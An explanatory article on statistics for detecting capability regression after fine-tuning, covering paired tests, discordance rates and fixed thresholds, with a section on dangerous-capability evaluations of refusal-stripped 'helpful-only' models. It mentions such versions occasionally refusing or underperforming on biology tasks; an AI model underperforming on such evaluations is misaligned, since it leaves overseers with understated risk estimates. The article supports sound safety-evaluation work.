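# Testing whether a fine-tuned model has lost capability: fixed percentage-point thresholds and per-question significance tests

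## What a capability regression is and why safety evaluations test for one

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to change how it behaves. A developer might fine-tune a language model to refuse to help with crimes, follow a house style or handle Danish better. This training can also affect abilities the developer did not intend to change. For example, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may become slightly worse at arithmetic. A *capability regression* is a real loss of this kind, meaning a fall in the fine-tuned model's expected accuracy on some type of task rather than just a lower score on one run.

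To test for a capability regression, the developer gives the same N questions to the model before fine-tuning (the *baseline model*) and to the fine-tuned model, then counts each model's correct answers. The questions mostly come from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. If the fine-tuned model gets fewer right, the developer has to decide whether fine-tuning did damage or whether a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

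One test for a capability regression sets a fixed limit, such as 2 percentage points, and any model whose accuracy drops by more than that fails. Another compares the original and fine-tuned models' answers to each question. The fine-tuned model fails if the questions it newly gets wrong outnumber those it newly gets right by more than chance would explain. The two tests can give opposite results for the same pair of models, and either can be wrong.

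### The observed drop and the true loss

A benchmark score is an estimate of a model's accuracy. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) works through the statistics for models that engineers have altered to run faster or more cheaply, but the mathematics applies to any kind of alteration. The paper defines accuracy as a model's expected score over a whole distribution of questions, and treats the N benchmark questions as independent random draws from that distribution. This is an idealisation, since people often pick benchmark questions by hand. The *true loss* is the difference in accuracy between the original and altered models. The *observed drop* is the difference between their scores on the N questions in the benchmark. Another N questions of the same type would give a different observed drop, but the true loss would be the same.

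Percentage points and per cent are easy to confuse. If accuracy falls from 70% to 68%, the drop is 2 percentage points, or 2.9% of the original score. A fall from 20% to 18% is also 2 points, but it is 10% of the original score. A limit of "2%" is therefore ambiguous. If it is read as a relative limit, a model that started at 70% would fail after a drop of just 1.4 points. Drops and losses below are in percentage points.

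It can also be unclear whether a verdict applies to one fine-tuned model or to the training method that produced it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They then gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, that share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This score measures safety rather than accuracy, but the same problem applies to accuracy. Some of the spread is luck in a single evaluation, and some arises because repeated training runs produce different models, each with its own expected score. A verdict on the training method therefore needs several runs, since a test on one fine-tuned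 model can support a verdict only on that model.

### Four outcomes for each question

Since both models answer the same questions, their scores are not independent. Kübler and colleagues compare the situation to a medical trial that measures the same patients before and after treatment. The useful record is then a table of how the two models fared on each question. Here is one for 200 questions:

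| | Baseline model right | Baseline model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned model right** | 126 (both right) | 10 (gained, *c*) |
| **Fine-tuned model wrong** | 14 (lost, *b*) | 50 (both wrong) |

The baseline model answers 126 + 14 = 140 questions correctly, or 70%. The fine-tuned model answers 126 + 10 = 136, or 68%. The 126 questions that both get right count equally towards both scores and cancel out of the difference, and the 50 that both get wrong add nothing to either. What remains is the *lost questions*, which only the baseline model answers correctly, and the *gained questions*, which only the fine-tuned model does:

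observed drop = (b − c)/N = (14 − 10)/200 = 2 points

discordance rate d = (b + c)/N = (14 + 10)/200 = 12%

The *discordance rate* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. It matters because a developer cannot tell from the two overall scores how many results changed. On a 200-question benchmark, a 2-point drop could come from losing four questions and gaining none, a discordance rate of 2%, or from losing 52 and gaining 48, a rate of 50%. In the second case, fine-tuning changed the results on half the questions, and a net loss of four among 100 changed results is weak evidence that the model has lost capability.

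### The statistical vocabulary, on the same 200 questions

A statistical test can help judge whether 14 losses against 10 gains are good evidence of a regression. It starts from a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that the test may reject, which here is that the two models have the same expected accuracy. If that is true, a question on which they disagree is as likely to be a loss as a gain, and 24 disagreements behave like 24 tosses of a fair coin.

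The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the actual one if the null hypothesis holds. Fourteen or more heads in 24 fair tosses come up about 27% of the time, so the p-value is 0.27. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The *significance level* is a cut-off that the tester fixes beforehand, and a p-value below it counts as evidence of a regression. Kübler and colleagues use the customary 5%, which they say has no deeper meaning. The example's p-value is well above that level. With 24 disagreements, the fine-tuned model would have to lose at least 17 questions and gain at most 7 for this test to flag it, an observed drop of at least 5 points.

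A *confidence interval* gives a range of true losses that fit the data. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. In the example, the standard approximation gives an interval from a gain of 2.8 points to a loss of 6.8 points. The results on the 200 questions are therefore consistent with no loss, but also with a loss more than three times as large as the observed one.

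A *false alarm* (type I error) is a verdict of regression when capability has not fallen, and a *missed regression* (type II error) is a verdict of no regression when it has. The significance level limits only false alarms. At a 5% level, a developer who tests many harmless fine-tunes will wrongly flag at most about one in twenty. The chance of missing a regression depends on *power*, the probability that a rule flags a true loss of a stated size. If the true loss is 2 points and the discordance rate is 12%, the approximate formula that Kübler and colleagues give yields a power of about 20% for 200 questions, so the test would miss the regression about four times in five.

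### Checking safety training for side effects

Safety researchers run such comparisons for two main purposes, and the errors have different prices in each.

One purpose of testing for a regression is to find out how much capability, if any, a safety measure removes. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) calls it crucial to assess how any intervention that may make a model refuse more often affects capability. The study concerns pretraining rather than fine-tuning, but it uses a typical set of seven standard benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense and mathematics. It measures helpfulness separately, by sending the models harmless requests and having another model rate the replies from full help to full refusal. This separation is sensible because a model that declines a chemistry question scores zero on it even if it knows the answer, and a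 developer would fix excessive caution differently from lost knowledge. Anthropic's 2026 work on automated alignment research also included a capability check.

If a test misses a regression, the developer ships a weaker model and may recommend the method to others as harmless to capability. If the test raises a false alarm, the developer discards a safety method that worked. Which error is worse depends on how much capability was really lost and how much the method improved safety. A developer might gladly give up one point of accuracy for a large gain in safety, but would be wrong to give up ten for a small one. False alarms are probably harder to notice later, since few people return to a method that failed its check, whereas users may well complain about a model that has got worse.

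The capability check also helps researchers interpret the safety score. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned small models from three families on harmless data in nine languages and measured how often each one then complied with harmful requests. They also ran TinyMMLU, a shortened version of a broad knowledge test, on every model and found that shifts in safety mostly did not track shifts in capability. But the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, generally complied less often with both harmful and harmless requests after fine-tuning, which they read as a possible sign that the model was breaking down. Without the other results, the drop in compliance with harmful requests would have looked like a safety gain.

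A loss of capability can also be mistaken for a loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained models on quiz datasets whose answers are a single letter or a yes or no. Some of the models lost the ability to answer coherently and gave single-character replies to safety questions too. Llama Guard, an automated classifier that labels responses as safe or unsafe, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

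### Measuring dangerous capabilities with the refusals removed

The other purpose is to check models that developers have deliberately made less safe. Before a release, a developer may want to know whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If the model refuses to discuss the subject, it will score badly, but its score won't measure what it could do if someone got round the refusals. So evaluators often test a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic describes in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a version without safeguards or other harmlessness training.

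Evaluating a version of a model without mitigations is only informative if that version is as capable as the model it stands in for. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) says that the version without mitigations should have similar or greater capabilities on uncontroversial topics, where neither version refuses. The paper also notes that developers may train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time. In that case, there is no earlier refusal-free model to use, and the developer has to make one. If the developer makes it by fine-tuning, checking that it is still as capable is a test for capability regression, with the safety-trained model as the baseline.

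OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published for anyone to download and modify. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave the model additional training that brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero. They report that such training can preserve capability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed this testing and concluded that even the adversarially fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" capability level in either area. The findings contributed to the decision to release the model. If the fine-tuning had damaged the model's reasoning, that damage would explain some of the gap between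 its scores and the "High" level. The biology and cybersecurity training counteracts this error because it aimed to raise the scores, but the conclusion still depends partly on the claim that general capability survived.

Developers do not always compare the model they test with the final one. In June 2026 Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model. Expert red-teaming, trials of how much the model helps people with weapons-related tasks, and automated tests on known biological weapons all used a helpful-only version from earlier in training. Anthropic states in a footnote that it did not directly compare this version with the final Mythos 5 but expected its risk-relevant capabilities to be broadly similar. The helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing, or underperformed, on a small fraction of the biology tasks, which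 Anthropic judged too minor to affect its conclusions. That judgment may well be right, and Anthropic ran other tests, on novel biological design, with the final model. However, the card describes the decision that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons as much less clear than for earlier models, and a few missing points of capability matter most when a decision is close. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again took several scores from an earlier helpful-only version and again saw occasional refusals and underperformance.

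Even a small loss of capability can change the result of a safety evaluation. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 on its long virology tasks as notable, and Opus 5 scored 0.802 on one of them. A loss of half a percentage point would have put that score below the threshold, although Opus 5 scored well above it on the other virology task and no release decision depended on this one number. As a safeguard, Anthropic tests several snapshots, including the helpful-only version, and reports the highest score on each evaluation as an estimate of the model's ceiling. Taking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate capability, which is the cautious direction for a risk assessment. This helps less on tasks that every other snapshot refuses, because the highest score then comes from the helpful-only version even if that version has lost capability.

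In this setting, a missed regression makes the risk look smaller than it is, which may lead a developer to release a model or choose lighter safeguards. A false alarm uses some computing time and causes a few days' delay while the developer makes a better helpful-only version. Ordinary significance testing nevertheless puts limiting false alarms first. Kübler and colleagues treat a cap on false alarms as a necessary condition for any useful test, and only then try to make missed regressions as rare as possible. That suits an engineer who does not want to reject a harmless speed-up. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, it means that a small or careless check, with low power, is the most likely to find no regression. A developer who wants to claim that capability survived needs a rule that puts the burden of proof on that claim, starting from a *margin*, the largest loss it declared acceptable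 before seeing the results.

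## Why accuracy changes when capability has not

Two models with the same expected accuracy will rarely get the same score on 200 questions. Before interpreting a drop, a developer needs to know how large a drop could occur without any loss of capability. Some of this random variation is visible in the question-by-question results, so a developer can estimate it with a *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The rest comes from choices the developer made only once, such as the training seed or the wording of the prompt, and a single comparison can't show how much those choices affected the scores.

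### Noise from the questions and the answers

The choice of questions affects accuracy even when a model always gives the same answer to the same question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions where one model gets a random 50 right and another gets a random 52 right. Each count has a standard deviation of 5 questions, so two equally good models could easily differ by 2.

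Accuracy can also change because a language model's answers are usually partly random. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each token at random according to probabilities it has computed. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. A model that solves a problem on 60% of attempts will get it right on some runs and wrong on others, even though its ability has not changed.

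*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against trying to reduce noise in accuracy scores by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token. In the paper's example, a model takes a true-or-false test on which its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, it always gets the questions above 0.5 right and the others wrong. The variance of a single result is 1/4 at either temperature. At the normal temperature, two-thirds of that variance comes from randomness in the answers, which the developer could reduce by asking each question several times. At temperature zero, all of it comes from the choice of questions, so asking again doesn't help. Temperature zero can also change the expected score. If the chances ran from 1/3 to 1, accuracy would go from 67% to 75%.

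Even at temperature zero, reruns can give different results. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so a long sum can depend slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the hardware or the number of requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and in long reasoning everything after that token may differ. A developer can measure this by running the unchanged baseline model twice and counting the questions whose result changes. Kübler and colleagues use rerun controls for this purpose.

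Scores on multiple-choice tests include lucky guesses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Under that assumption, a model that knows a third of the answers on a four-option test scores 50%, because it also guesses a quarter of the rest correctly. If fine-tuning leaves its knowledge unchanged but reshuffles its guesses, about 12.5% of its answers will go from right to wrong and another 12.5% from wrong to right, so a quarter of the results will change.

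### The seed of the fine-tuning run

Fraser and colleagues' repeated training runs showed how much the random seed alone can change a safety score. Wang tested the seed's effect on accuracy by comparing pairs of models trained with different seeds. If the seed made no real difference, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. On NQ, a set of factual questions, the share was higher, so some seeds produced better models than others. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the share was below 5%.

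A study of compression gives a better idea of how large the effect is. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compressed four models with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, which store a model's weights at lower precision. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights, and Singh drew five different samples from the same source. On 1,000 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of one GPTQ-compressed model varied by 4.8 points across the five samples, while the average gap between the two methods was 0.58 points. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. Fine-tuning may be more or less sensitive to chance than compression is.

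Adding questions to a test does not reduce this kind of noise. Luck in sampling an answer affects each question separately and largely averages out over a long test, but a training seed produces one model whose strengths and weaknesses affect many questions at once. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test with about 14,000 questions, Singh found that the standard deviation across text samples was 1.6 to 5.9 times the standard error due to the questions.

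For a claim about a training method, the number of training runs matters as well as the number of questions. Suppose the models a method produces have true accuracies with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one run, the estimate of the method's average effect has a standard error of at least 2 points, however many questions the benchmark has. With five runs, that minimum falls to 2/√5, or about 0.9 points. This variation between runs doesn't affect a verdict on one particular model.

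### Prompt format and answer extraction

Scoring can change measured accuracy more than anything described so far. On GSM8K, the model writes out its working in ordinary text, and a program then extracts the final answer. When Singh changed the extraction rule, one model's reported accuracy rose from 0.232 to 0.566 on identical outputs. If a developer had scored the baseline model with one rule and the fine-tuned model with the other, the observed drop could have been 33 percentage points, which would have been overwhelming evidence of a regression under any significance test.

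Singh followed this up with a small exploratory study of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 400 questions from MMLU and 200 from GSM8K. Across five changes to the evaluation settings, the share of questions whose result changed was 0.84 to 1.59 times the average share that changed when Singh replaced the model with a compressed version. A study this small is weak evidence for a general rate, but it is enough reason to seriously consider unmatched settings as a possible cause whenever two scores differ.

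Using the same prompt and extraction rule for both models removes the mismatch, but it does not help if fine-tuning has changed how the model presents its answers. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on programming data gave a number instead of the letter of an option, or put the answer inside Python code. They warn that the losses and gains they counted for these models depend heavily on the extraction method. A statistical test will correctly report a difference for such a model, because it would score lower on fresh questions too under the same rule. The test cannot show whether the model has lost knowledge or only the habit of answering with a letter, but a developer can often find out by reading the model's answers to a few dozen of the lost questions.

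The following table shows which kinds of noise a comparison of two fixed models covers. Noise that changes individual results separately adds to the counts of lost and gained questions, so a standard error calculated from those counts includes it. That standard error does not include a shift that affects the whole run.

| Source of noise | Covered by the standard error of one comparison? |
|---|---|
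| Choice of questions | Yes, if the questions are independent |
| Random sampling of answers | Yes |
| Numerical differences between reruns | Yes, as far as they affect each question separately |
| Seed of the fine-tuning run | No, this needs several training runs |
| Prompt format and answer extraction | No, this needs runs with other settings |

### The standard error of the observed drop

Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a model's expected accuracy is p, a single result has variance p(1 − p), and the average of N independent results has variance p(1 − p)/N. If the two models answered separate sets of N questions and had the same expected accuracy, the variances of their scores would add up, which gives

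unpaired standard error = √(2p(1 − p)/N)

For 200 questions and an accuracy of 50%, this is √(0.5/200) = 0.05, or 5.0 points.

When both models answer the same questions, the developer can work with the difference on each question instead. Let D be 1 for a lost question, −1 for a gained question and 0 for a question on which the models agree. The average of D over the benchmark is (b − c)/N, the observed drop. D² is 1 on every question where exactly one model is right and 0 elsewhere, so its expected value is the discordance rate d. The variance of D is the expected value of D² minus the square of the expected value of D, which is d − δ², where δ is the true loss. Hence

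paired standard error = √((d − δ²)/N) ≈ √(d/N)

The approximation is exact when there is no true loss. If the loss is 2 points, δ² is 0.0004, which is negligible next to a discordance rate of 0.12. For 200 questions and d = 0.12, the paired standard error is √(0.12/200) = 0.024, or 2.4 points. With no loss of capability, about 95% of observed changes would therefore fall within 4.8 points of zero. Under the unpaired formula, that range would be within 9.8 points of zero.

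The paired figure is smaller because both models answer the same questions. If a benchmark happens to contain many easy questions, both scores rise, and subtracting one from the other removes the rise. The unpaired formula assumes that the two scores vary independently, and its 2p(1 − p) term is the discordance rate of two models whose results are unrelated. At 50% accuracy, such models would disagree on half the questions, whereas a fine-tuned model usually still answers correctly most of the questions its baseline model did. To match the paired precision in this example, an unpaired comparison would need 0.5/0.12 = 4.2 times as many questions, or more than 800.

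Pairing is an old statistical method, but it was not standard practice in language-model evaluation when Miller argued for it in November 2024. At the time, question-and-answer benchmark results rarely had error bars at all. Miller proposed computing the standard error from the difference between the two models' scores on each question. He called the gain in precision "free" because it needs no new data. He expected it even for unrelated models, since models tend to agree on which questions are hard. By his formula, pairing halves the variance of the difference if the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, although the paper's worked example incorrectly gives the reduction as a third.

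Later measurements on real models suggest a gain of about that size. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of different models from a public leaderboard, an unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Kotawala also warns that people planning a paired test can get too low a number if they multiply an unpaired calculator's answer by one minus the correlation between the models. With this correction, three of the five formulas and tools compared gave about 515 questions when the correct number was 1,028.

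### Prediction noise and data noise

Miller split the variance of a score into a part due to the choice of questions and a part due to chance in the answers. In a later paper, first released in December 2025, Wang calls these *data noise* and *prediction noise* and measures both for the score difference within more than 100,000 pairs of models, across many benchmarks. The variance of the observed drop is the sum of the two.

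Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two training runs from the same checkpoint (a saved version of a model), tested on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it was about one-sixth as large. This is probably the closest case to comparing a fine-tuned model with its baseline. If it is typical, most of the noise in an observed drop comes from chance in the answers, and asking each question several times would remove much of it.

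The balance between prediction noise and data noise depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, which asks models to work out what a piece of code does, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total was about the same. This fits Miller's warning that a low temperature can turn prediction noise into data noise. Rerunning a benchmark a few times and reporting the spread of the scores is not enough, because the questions stay the same each time and the spread reflects only prediction noise.

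Wang derives a rule of thumb from these measurements for models that answer each question once. The paired standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), the same as the standard error of one model's score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, this gives about 4 points at 50% accuracy, while an unpaired comparison gives about 6. Using the rule means assuming a discordance rate of p(1 − p), which is 25% at 50% accuracy, about twice the 12% in the worked example.

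Wang explains the rule by how a model's chance of success varies across questions. On each benchmark, there are some questions that a model almost always gets right, some that it almost never does, and a smaller number in between. The Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the model's accuracy, describes this spread well. It implies that two models with the same chance of success on every question, answering independently, will disagree on p(1 − p) of the questions. Two runs of a single model meet these conditions exactly, so if a model answers half the questions correctly when sampling at an ordinary temperature, two of its runs may disagree on about a quarter of the questions. Wang notes exceptions, including multiple-choice tests on which models score close to chance.

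### Discordance rates in practice

Planning an evaluation requires a rough estimate of d, because the paired standard error depends on it. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. Each comparison covers one pair of models on one test or part of a test, and the models had between 1.3 billion and 405 billion parameters. The last column below gives √(d/N) with d set to the median rate.

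| Benchmark | Lower quartile of d | Median d | Upper quartile of d | Standard error for 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.107 | 0.141 | 0.169 | 2.7 points |
| MMLU | 0.093 | 0.140 | 0.259 | 2.6 points |
| WinoGrande | 0.067 | 0.092 | 0.221 | 2.1 points |
| GSM8K | 0.040 | 0.077 | 0.198 | 2.0 points |
| GPQA | 0.035 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 1.5 points |
| All comparisons | 0.064 | 0.120 | 0.225 | 2.4 points |

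The median change in accuracy was 2.2 points, and the median discordance rate was more than five times that. In 128 of the 145 comparisons where the two models had exactly the same accuracy, they got different questions right.

Singh notes that harder benchmarks don't necessarily have higher discordance rates, since GPQA is harder than MMLU but its rate is about a third as high. But some of that gap may come from differences between the models tested. Most of the comparisons use compressed versions of 2023-era models from an older leaderboard, with a median rate of 0.137. The rest use more recent compressed models from a single vendor, with a median rate of 0.048. The older leaderboard did not include GPQA, so the GPQA figures must come from the second group, whose compression is newer and gentler.

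Published figures for fine-tuned models are scattered. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B lost 9.1% of the MATH benchmark questions, while its accuracy fell from 46.2% to 39.7%. It must therefore have gained about 2.6% of the questions. That makes the discordance rate about 0.12, close to Singh's median for MATH, though in this case most of the disagreement was a real loss.

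*TALAN* (2026) compares two fine-tuned versions of the same model with each other rather than with the baseline. For each of four models, the two versions disagreed on 32 to 39 of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond (16% to 20%). That is more than three times Singh's median for GPQA. Part of the difference might be because two fine-tuned versions can each move away from the baseline in a different direction. The counts need some caution, as the paper gives one model a net lead of 17 questions in one table and 13 in another.

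Harmon and colleagues have the broadest evidence, from almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 benchmarks. They describe the share of lost questions as mostly low to moderate, with larger losses in cultural and factual knowledge and for some models trained on narrow data. They sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, so some of the changes they counted are probably prediction noise. They subtract an estimate of the changes due to guessing, but that doesn't account for a model that reasons its way to the right answer on one attempt and fails on the next.

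For planning, a disagreement rate between 0.05 and 0.25 seems more realistic for fine-tuned models than a constant 0.12, which nothing above justifies. With 200 questions, that range gives a standard error between 1.6 and 3.5 points. Once both models have answered the questions, the developer can count the disagreements instead of guessing.

### Questions that come in groups

All the formulas above assume that the questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests include the same problem in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so five questions on one passage provide less information than five questions on separate passages.

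Survey statisticians measure the loss of precision from grouping with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing N by the design effect gives the effective number of questions. Suppose 200 questions come from 40 passages with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 2.2, so the 200 questions give as much precision as about 91 independent ones, and a paired standard error of 2.4 points becomes 3.6.

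The effect of grouped questions on the standard error varies widely between benchmarks. Miller computed standard errors with and without a correction for groups, using results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

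*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that a model's score varies more when a test of fixed size draws on fewer sources. GSM-Symbolic creates many versions of each maths problem from a template, for example by changing the numbers. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. In SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software repository were much less correlated, with a median correlation of about 0.03, but 40 tasks from two repositories still measured a score only about as precisely as 26 tasks drawn at random.

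Qiu's figures and Miller's ratios describe the score of one model. A paired comparison depends instead on how correlated the differences between the two models' scores are within each group of questions. If a passage is equally difficult for both models, its difficulty cancels out and the grouping has little effect on the test. But losses will cluster if fine-tuning has damaged a skill that only some groups need. A model that has become worse at one type of maths problem may now fail all ten translations of a problem it used to solve, and a test that counts these as ten separate losses will overstate the evidence.

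Kotawala's results suggest that this matters in practice. The top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, form nine pairs of neighbours in the ranking. When Kotawala treated all 12,032 questions as independent, the test was too small to separate four of those pairs reliably. When Kotawala allowed for correlation within the benchmark's 14 subjects, it was too small to separate six.

Miller gives a paired standard error formula that accounts for groups of questions, but the formula needs a reasonable number of groups. In Qiu's tests with tasks from only two repositories, 95% intervals built by resampling whole repositories contained the model's true score only 53% of the time. With so few groups, the data contain almost no information about how much groups differ, so the developer has to estimate this variation from earlier evaluations or add questions from new sources.

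## Fixed percentage-point thresholds and their error rates

The simplest test flags a regression if the observed drop is larger than a fixed number of percentage points, t, chosen by the developer. With t = 2 and 200 questions, the fine-tuned model fails if it loses at least five more questions than it gains. The model in the worked example lost 14 questions and gained 10, an observed drop of exactly 2 points. It therefore passes, but would have failed if it had lost one more question.

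### Limits in recent safety papers

Some papers on safety training and unlearning set a numerical limit on how much accuracy a model may lose. Others only call a drop small, which implies a limit.

*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) comes close to using a 2-point rule. It studies unlearning, which is training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model, and applies 14 existing unlearning methods to Llama 3 models of three sizes. All but one of the 42 unlearned models scored within 2 percentage points of the original on MMLU, and the paper concludes that unlearning leaves MMLU "essentially intact". *RepSelect* (2026), another unlearning paper, instead limits how far the model's predictions on Wikipedia text may move from the original model's, then uses MMLU to check that this limit protects general ability.

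Two papers on safety training describe their models' drops in capability in words. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained four models to be warm towards users without becoming easier to persuade to give harmful answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged form of safety training with the standard form.

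| Paper | Models compared | Fall in MMLU accuracy | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crossing the Margin Cliff* | Unlearned models and the original | At most 1.9 points, apart from one fall of 11.7 | "essentially intact" |
| *RepSelect* | Unlearned models and the original | 0.9 to 2.6 points at the tighter limits | "comparable" |
| Cheung and Yang | Fine-tuned models and their baselines | 1.5 to 3.9 points | "declines modestly" |
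| *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* | Staged and standard safety training | 0.9 to 3.0 points | "falls slightly" |

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so chance explains very little of these drops. The largest fall that *Crossing the Margin Cliff* counts as within 0.02 was from 61.6% to 59.7%. That is more than three standard errors, using a standard error of about 0.6 points from the unpaired formula, which overstates the noise. By the same calculation, the smallest of Cheung and Yang's four drops is about 2.7 standard errors. Unless the grouping of MMLU's questions by subject adds a lot of noise, these models got slightly worse at MMLU, though "modest" may be a fair description of the size of the loss. Cheung and Yang tested their safety results for significance but not their MMLU results. A strict 2-point rule would have failed three of their four models.

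A larger drop can also be weaker evidence of lost capability. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, staged training lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU score by 0.9 points, and the score varied by only about 0.1 points across three training seeds. LLaMA-3-8B's HellaSwag score fell by 3.2 points, but the reported spread across seeds was 1.3 points for standard training and 1.7 for staged training. A 2-point limit would flag only the second drop, although the first is much better evidence that staged training reduces accuracy.

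A limit also has to apply to the right comparison, which for lost capability is between the model before and after fine-tuning. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Creed*, fine-tuned three models on safety examples written in four different styles and reported no meaningful loss of capability because, for each model, the four versions differed by at most 0.24 points on MMLU and 0.94 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The results table omits the models' scores before fine-tuning. If all four versions had lost 5 points, the differences between them would have been just as small. Similarly, the figures from *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* show how much more capability a model loses with staged training than with standard safety training. Measuring the total loss would require the model's scores before either kind of training.

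### The case for a fixed limit

Anyone can apply a fixed threshold to two published scores, whereas a per-question test requires both models' results on every question, which papers often don't release. A fixed threshold also doesn't require an estimate of the discordance rate.

Setting the limit before running the evaluation stops a developer from excusing a disappointing result afterwards, but only if the limit stays fixed. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* proposes a further training step and reports that 11 of 14 methods stayed within 0.03 of their previous MMLU score on the largest model. It uses a limit of 0.02 for the middle-sized model and 0.064 for the smallest. With a limit of 0.02, the count for the largest model would have been 10. The paper openly names the methods that failed badly, but limits chosen to summarise results can't also be used to test those results.

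The most important advantage of a fixed limit is that it is based on the size of the loss, which is usually what the developer cares about. By contrast, a 5% significance test on 12,000 questions with a discordance rate of 12% flags any observed drop above about half a point. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* weighs its MMLU losses against a 16.5-point fall in the attack success rate. Kübler and colleagues favour significance testing, but accept that users may care more about the size of a drop and that a model with some loss can still be useful.

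A fixed limit works well for large losses. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compares publicly available fine-tuned models with the instruction-tuned models they came from, and finds pooled drops in general capability of 9.5 points for Llama and 9.2 points for Qwen. With 200 questions, a 2-point limit would flag a true loss of that size about 99% of the time, even at a discordance rate of 20%.

### How often the rule is wrong

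For smaller losses, the error rates follow from the standard error of the observed drop. If the true loss is δ, the observed drop is approximately normally distributed around δ with standard error √(d/N). The probability that the rule flags the model is therefore

P(flag) = 1 − Φ((t − δ)/√(d/N))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and t and δ are written as proportions (0.02 for 2 points). For 200 questions and a discordance rate of 0.12, the standard error is 2.45 points. If there is no true loss, the limit of 2 points is 2/2.45 = 0.82 standard errors above the expected drop of zero, and a normal variable exceeds that about 21% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

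| True loss | N = 200 | N = 1,000 | N = 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 3% | Almost never |
| 1 point | 34% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 points | 42% | 32% | 6% |
| 2 points | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 points | 66% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 5 points | 89% | 99.7% | Almost always |

*Probability that a 2-point limit flags the fine-tuned model, at a discordance rate of 12%.*

With 200 questions, the rule fails about one in five harmless fine-tunes and passes about one in nine models that have lost 5 points. More questions reduce both errors, but the rule still misses most regressions smaller than 2 points. With 12,000 questions, it separates losses well above 2 points from losses well below, but a model with a true loss of 1.5 points passes about 94% of the time.

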